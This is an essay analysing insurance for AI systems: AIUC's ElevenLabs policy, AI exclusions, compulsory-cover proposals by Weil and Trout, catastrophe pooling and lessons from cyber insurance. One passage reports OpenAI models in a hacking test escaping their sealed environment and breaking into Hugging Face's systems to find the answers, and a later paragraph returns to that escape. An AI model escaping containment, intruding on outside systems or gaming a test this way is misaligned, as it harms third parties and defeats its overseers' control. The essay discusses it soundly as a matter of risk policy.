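ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents for businesses, got its insurance policy in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes it as the first for an AI agent.

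Auditors compare ElevenLabs's safeguards with the AIUC-1 standard, and testers attack its agent. Underwriters then use the results when deciding whether to offer cover and on what terms. ElevenLabs can show the certificate to a business deciding whether to let the agent talk to its customers.

The policy covers data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. An example of such a loss came in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The sum was only about C$800, but an agent that repeats such a mistake to thousands of callers could cost its owner far more.

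AIUC sells insurance to AI companies so that they can protect their business customers. This is closer to third-party (liability) insurance, which pays for harm the policyholder does to others, than to the fire policies behind UL. If a bank used an insured voice agent that quoted customers the wrong interest rate, the bank would seek compensation for its losses from the agent's maker, which would then claim on its policy.

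It is less clear how much the insurer would pay. AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, but it is the only source for that figure, and ElevenLabs' own limit could be lower. Neely credits AIUC with the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, four times the most that AIUC says a policy will pay. GovAI thinks limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

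A policy's exclusions matter as much as its limit, but the full wording of the ElevenLabs policy does not appear to be public. A policy that covered only false statements and leaks would not cover other harm by an agent, such as deleting a customer's files.

Traditional insurers back the policies. Coverager reports that AIUC calls them "the world's most trusted insurers" but does not name them. AIUC writes the standard and arranges the cover, while other companies pay claims. This weakens the founders' argument somewhat, because those insurers, rather than AIUC, have the most to lose from a lenient test. They can withdraw if claims run high, but by then the agents will have caused the damage. It is unclear how much of each loss AIUC bears itself.

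No claims record appears to be public either. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others, or how readily the insurers pay. Among buyers, start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate at the launch (Konrad, 2025).

AIUC already has a competitor. Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* describes a San Francisco start-up, founded in 2026, that scores AI agents and then sells liability insurance for incidents in which an agent acts on its own. Klaimee also relies on outside insurance capacity, arranged through Algorithmic Insurance Services. A developer who fails one company's assessment may be able to try the other's, an option that few makers of electrical goods had in 1917.

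## Do the conditions that made insurers effective against electrical fires hold for AI?

Fire insurers were liable for electrical fires before they had decided whether to cover them, which gave them a reason to pay for Merrill's laboratory. Insurers are in a similar position with AI, but many are trying to avoid the liability.

### Will insurers have to pay?

Most standard business policies predate the wide use of generative AI and neither mention nor exclude it, so insurers have not priced much of the risk. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could also lead to disputes over claims.

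Exclusions would end the uncertainty. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, made three exclusions for generative AI available. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of large insurers' requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. In July, ISO's parent company confirmed it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

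An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 "generative AI exclusion records" in force in August. If each record is one policy, the exclusions so far apply to a tiny share of American businesses.

Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June. It then added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). In November, Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). In December, the cyber insurer Coalition introduced clauses that confirm and widen its cover for AI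 (Insurance Journal, *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements*, 2026).

The exclusions may be a stage in the growth of a new market. Insurers also removed computer-related losses from general policies before they sold much cyber insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted".

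An insurer has as much reason to care about safety whether it covers AI deliberately or by accident, but it has less at stake if it covers only small losses. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single copyright settlement. A company without cover has some reason to be careful because it pays for its own losses, but no outside underwriter checks its work.

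### People outside the policy

A fire insurer's customer was usually the person whose property burned. Fires also spread to neighbours, but this could strengthen the insurer's interest in prevention. Cristian Trout, a research fellow at AIUC, points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that an owner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers most of the street gets much more of it.

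AI can harm people who have no connection to the developer or its insurer. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. Liability insurance can pay for such harm, but only if the developer is legally responsible and has bought enough cover.

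In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses this difference to argue that UL's history supports compulsory insurance. He objects to bills that would let developers choose and pay the IVO that certifies them. He says UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. He thinks UL can now rely on manufacturers' fees because the people who buy electrical goods are mostly the people the goods might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. AI customers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Developers could therefore look for a lenient certifier, as issuers of securities looked for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

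Weil's model is car insurance. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when a driver injures somebody else. Insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. It also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, which mainly protects people who did not buy the car.

UL's record only partly fits this argument. UL kept its reputation for decades while manufacturers paid its fees, but it probably owed this more to its near monopoly and to city inspectors than to buyers' own judgment. That history suggests a certifier paid by developers could work if the developers had no other certifier to choose, but it is weaker evidence that several competing IVOs would work.

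CSIS replies that IVOs would need a public licence, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer that relied on an IVO's findings would still have its own money at risk. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, paid for the CSIS report. Weil doubts that a government without the expertise to judge AI could tell when a verifier was being lenient. But he would let insurers hire outside evaluators, so the two proposals could be combined, with the insurer choosing and paying an IVO to do the testing.

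One drawback of compulsory insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of it in car insurance. It also cites a study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30 per cent safer still. These findings suggest that what the insurer does after selling the policy matters at least as much as the policy itself.

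### Testing something that keeps changing

UL's engineers could operate a switch six thousand times and expect the next one from the same factory to behave similarly. Tests of an AI model may predict its later behavior less well, because the developer may update it, customers may put it to new uses, and attackers may find new ways to manipulate it. The cost of a failure is also hard to predict. CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries.

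Weil proposes insuring the developer for a year at a time and pricing the policy on what an underwriter can observe, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how the developer releases its models. A major new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they had little evidence, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to examine. Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches before there were any past losses to go by.

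Trout points to nuclear power, where insurers could not deliberately cause failures as AIUC's testers can. In the 1970s, insurers still estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The government's latest estimate was one in every 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate is good evidence that they can price a rare danger with little data, as long as they know what the danger is. They did badly with terrorism before September 2001 and with business closures in the COVID-19 pandemic, which they had not thought to price.

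Frequent retesting would extend UL's factory visits, so this objection weakens the comparison with electricity less than it might seem to. Insurers can already assess some narrow uses of AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay out when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. More powerful models are harder to assess, partly because developers may restrict access to them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that such restrictions left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". It also estimated that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. A yearly policy would have to include continuous monitoring to keep up with that change.

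### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers can afford to pay for a burnt building because most of their other customers' buildings do not burn that year. But a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers cannot afford for one provider's mistake to produce "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Insurers have survived smaller events of this kind. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Trout finds that neither upset the cyber insurance market. But an AI catastrophe could be far larger, and an insurer has little reason to price losses it could never pay.

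Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If the insurer can be liable for at most $20 billion, its expected payout is $20 million a year. The premium would equal 4 per cent of the expected loss, before overheads, profit and a margin for uncertainty.

Suppose that a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm by $250 million, so it would be well worth buying. But it would save the insurer only $10 million, which is about the largest discount the insurer could offer. The developer would owe the remaining damages itself, so if it had $80 billion to lose, the safeguard would save it another $40 million in expected damages. The combined saving of $50 million is only half the cost of the safeguard.

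A judgment-proof company cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. Trout finds little evidence of this problem at the major AI developers in general, though he accepts that a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt them. Weil points out that insurers would also be judgment-proof in such a catastrophe. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

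For a remedy, Weil and CSIS both draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because private insurers would not cover nuclear power plants on their own. Each plant's operator carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all licensed reactors must contribute. This increases the money available to cover an accident and gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The original Act also promised federal money, though Trout notes that the government phased out that part as the industry took on more of the risk.

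CSIS cites a proposal by AIUC, insurers and researchers from AI companies to cover AI losses with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. A $30 billion fund would pay only about 6 per cent of the $500 billion loss in the example, so its main value would be in making developers watch one another. It would also be harder to run than the nuclear scheme. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator. An AI failure could spread through thousands of businesses, and someone would have to decide which of their losses came from the same event.

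Weil also argues that insurers can make the worst disasters less likely without pricing them, because some precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, would also help prevent disasters. That seems right for an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face. It seems less likely to hold for dangers such as help with a biological weapon, where the safeguards have little in common with those that stop an agent from misquoting a price.

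### Cyber insurance as a test of cooperation

Fire insurers shared the cost of testing and set their rates together. Insurers that compete on price have less reason to pay for safety research, because once they reduce a customer's risk, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium. Car insurers overcame this problem with a jointly funded institute, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception.

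Cyber insurance is the closest test for AI because it also deals with changing software and hidden incidents. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' overall risk. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

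Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which often failed to show whether a company had set up its safeguards properly. Insurers that inspected more thoroughly risked losing customers to competitors. They therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less for its insurance.

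Cyber insurers learned less from their own claims than they could have, because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place. A plaintiff could have used that record in court. Leaving it out protected the customer from liability but made future attacks harder to prevent. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI and want governments to require companies to report incidents.

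CSIS largely accepts their account. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become an established product, and even then insurers did not pool their data systematically or agree on standards that an auditor could check. But in the same report, CSIS also credits cyber insurers with determining how companies handled security in practice. Both could be true if insurers spread common safeguards without knowing how well those safeguards worked.

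Trout views cyber insurers more favourably. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, they spent about 32 per cent of their premium income on claims and related costs, which left them comfortably profitable. They now scan many customers' systems continuously and agree on some requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the ransomware surge to 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain the whole surge.

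The healthy profits show that insurers charged enough overall, but not that customers became safer, because an insurer can make money by charging large companies more. Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages a company from expanding a risky activity if the price rises with its scale. Such a premium could slow the spread of dangerous AI systems, but it would not reward a developer for building a safer one.

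### Where insurance would help most

Trout's framework for predicting when insurance reduces harm has two steps. He first identifies what would make a company take too little care without insurance, such as a race for market share or an inability to pay for a disaster. The worse these problems are, the more an insurer could help. He then asks whether insurers would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard their policies create.

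By this reasoning, insurance improves safety least when a product harms the customers who buy it, because they can switch to a competitor. It could improve safety most for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. An insurer with billions at stake cannot wait to learn about the danger from claims, so it has to study the causes in advance. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance had a weak effect on small, frequent pollution or even made it worse, but it appears to have reduced serious accidents such as leaks from underground storage tanks.

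Developers are unlikely to buy such cover voluntarily, and few insurers want to sell it. Trout therefore proposes requiring the few companies at the frontier of AI to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers told him that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects that few would offer cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Either body would probably have a monopoly, so it would have no rivals to benefit from its research.

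Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain from such a requirement. He says he completed the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. His conclusions are also inconvenient for AIUC in one respect, because they imply its current policies cover the kind of harm for which insurance adds the least value.

Insurance policies for AI agents mostly cover failures that hurt the business using the agent or that business's customers. The business can already refuse to renew its contract with a vendor whose agent performs badly. Insurance can still reassure a business that cannot judge an agent's safety, and it can compensate one whose contract with the vendor would otherwise leave it with the loss. OpenAI's standard business terms, for instance, limit most claims to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

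The policies are also small. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay much closer attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, and AIUC says it offers at most half that. Claims on smaller policies could give insurers data and experienced testers, but those claims would mostly involve refunds, leaks and wrong answers, so insurers would learn little about how often a model might break out of a test and attack another company.
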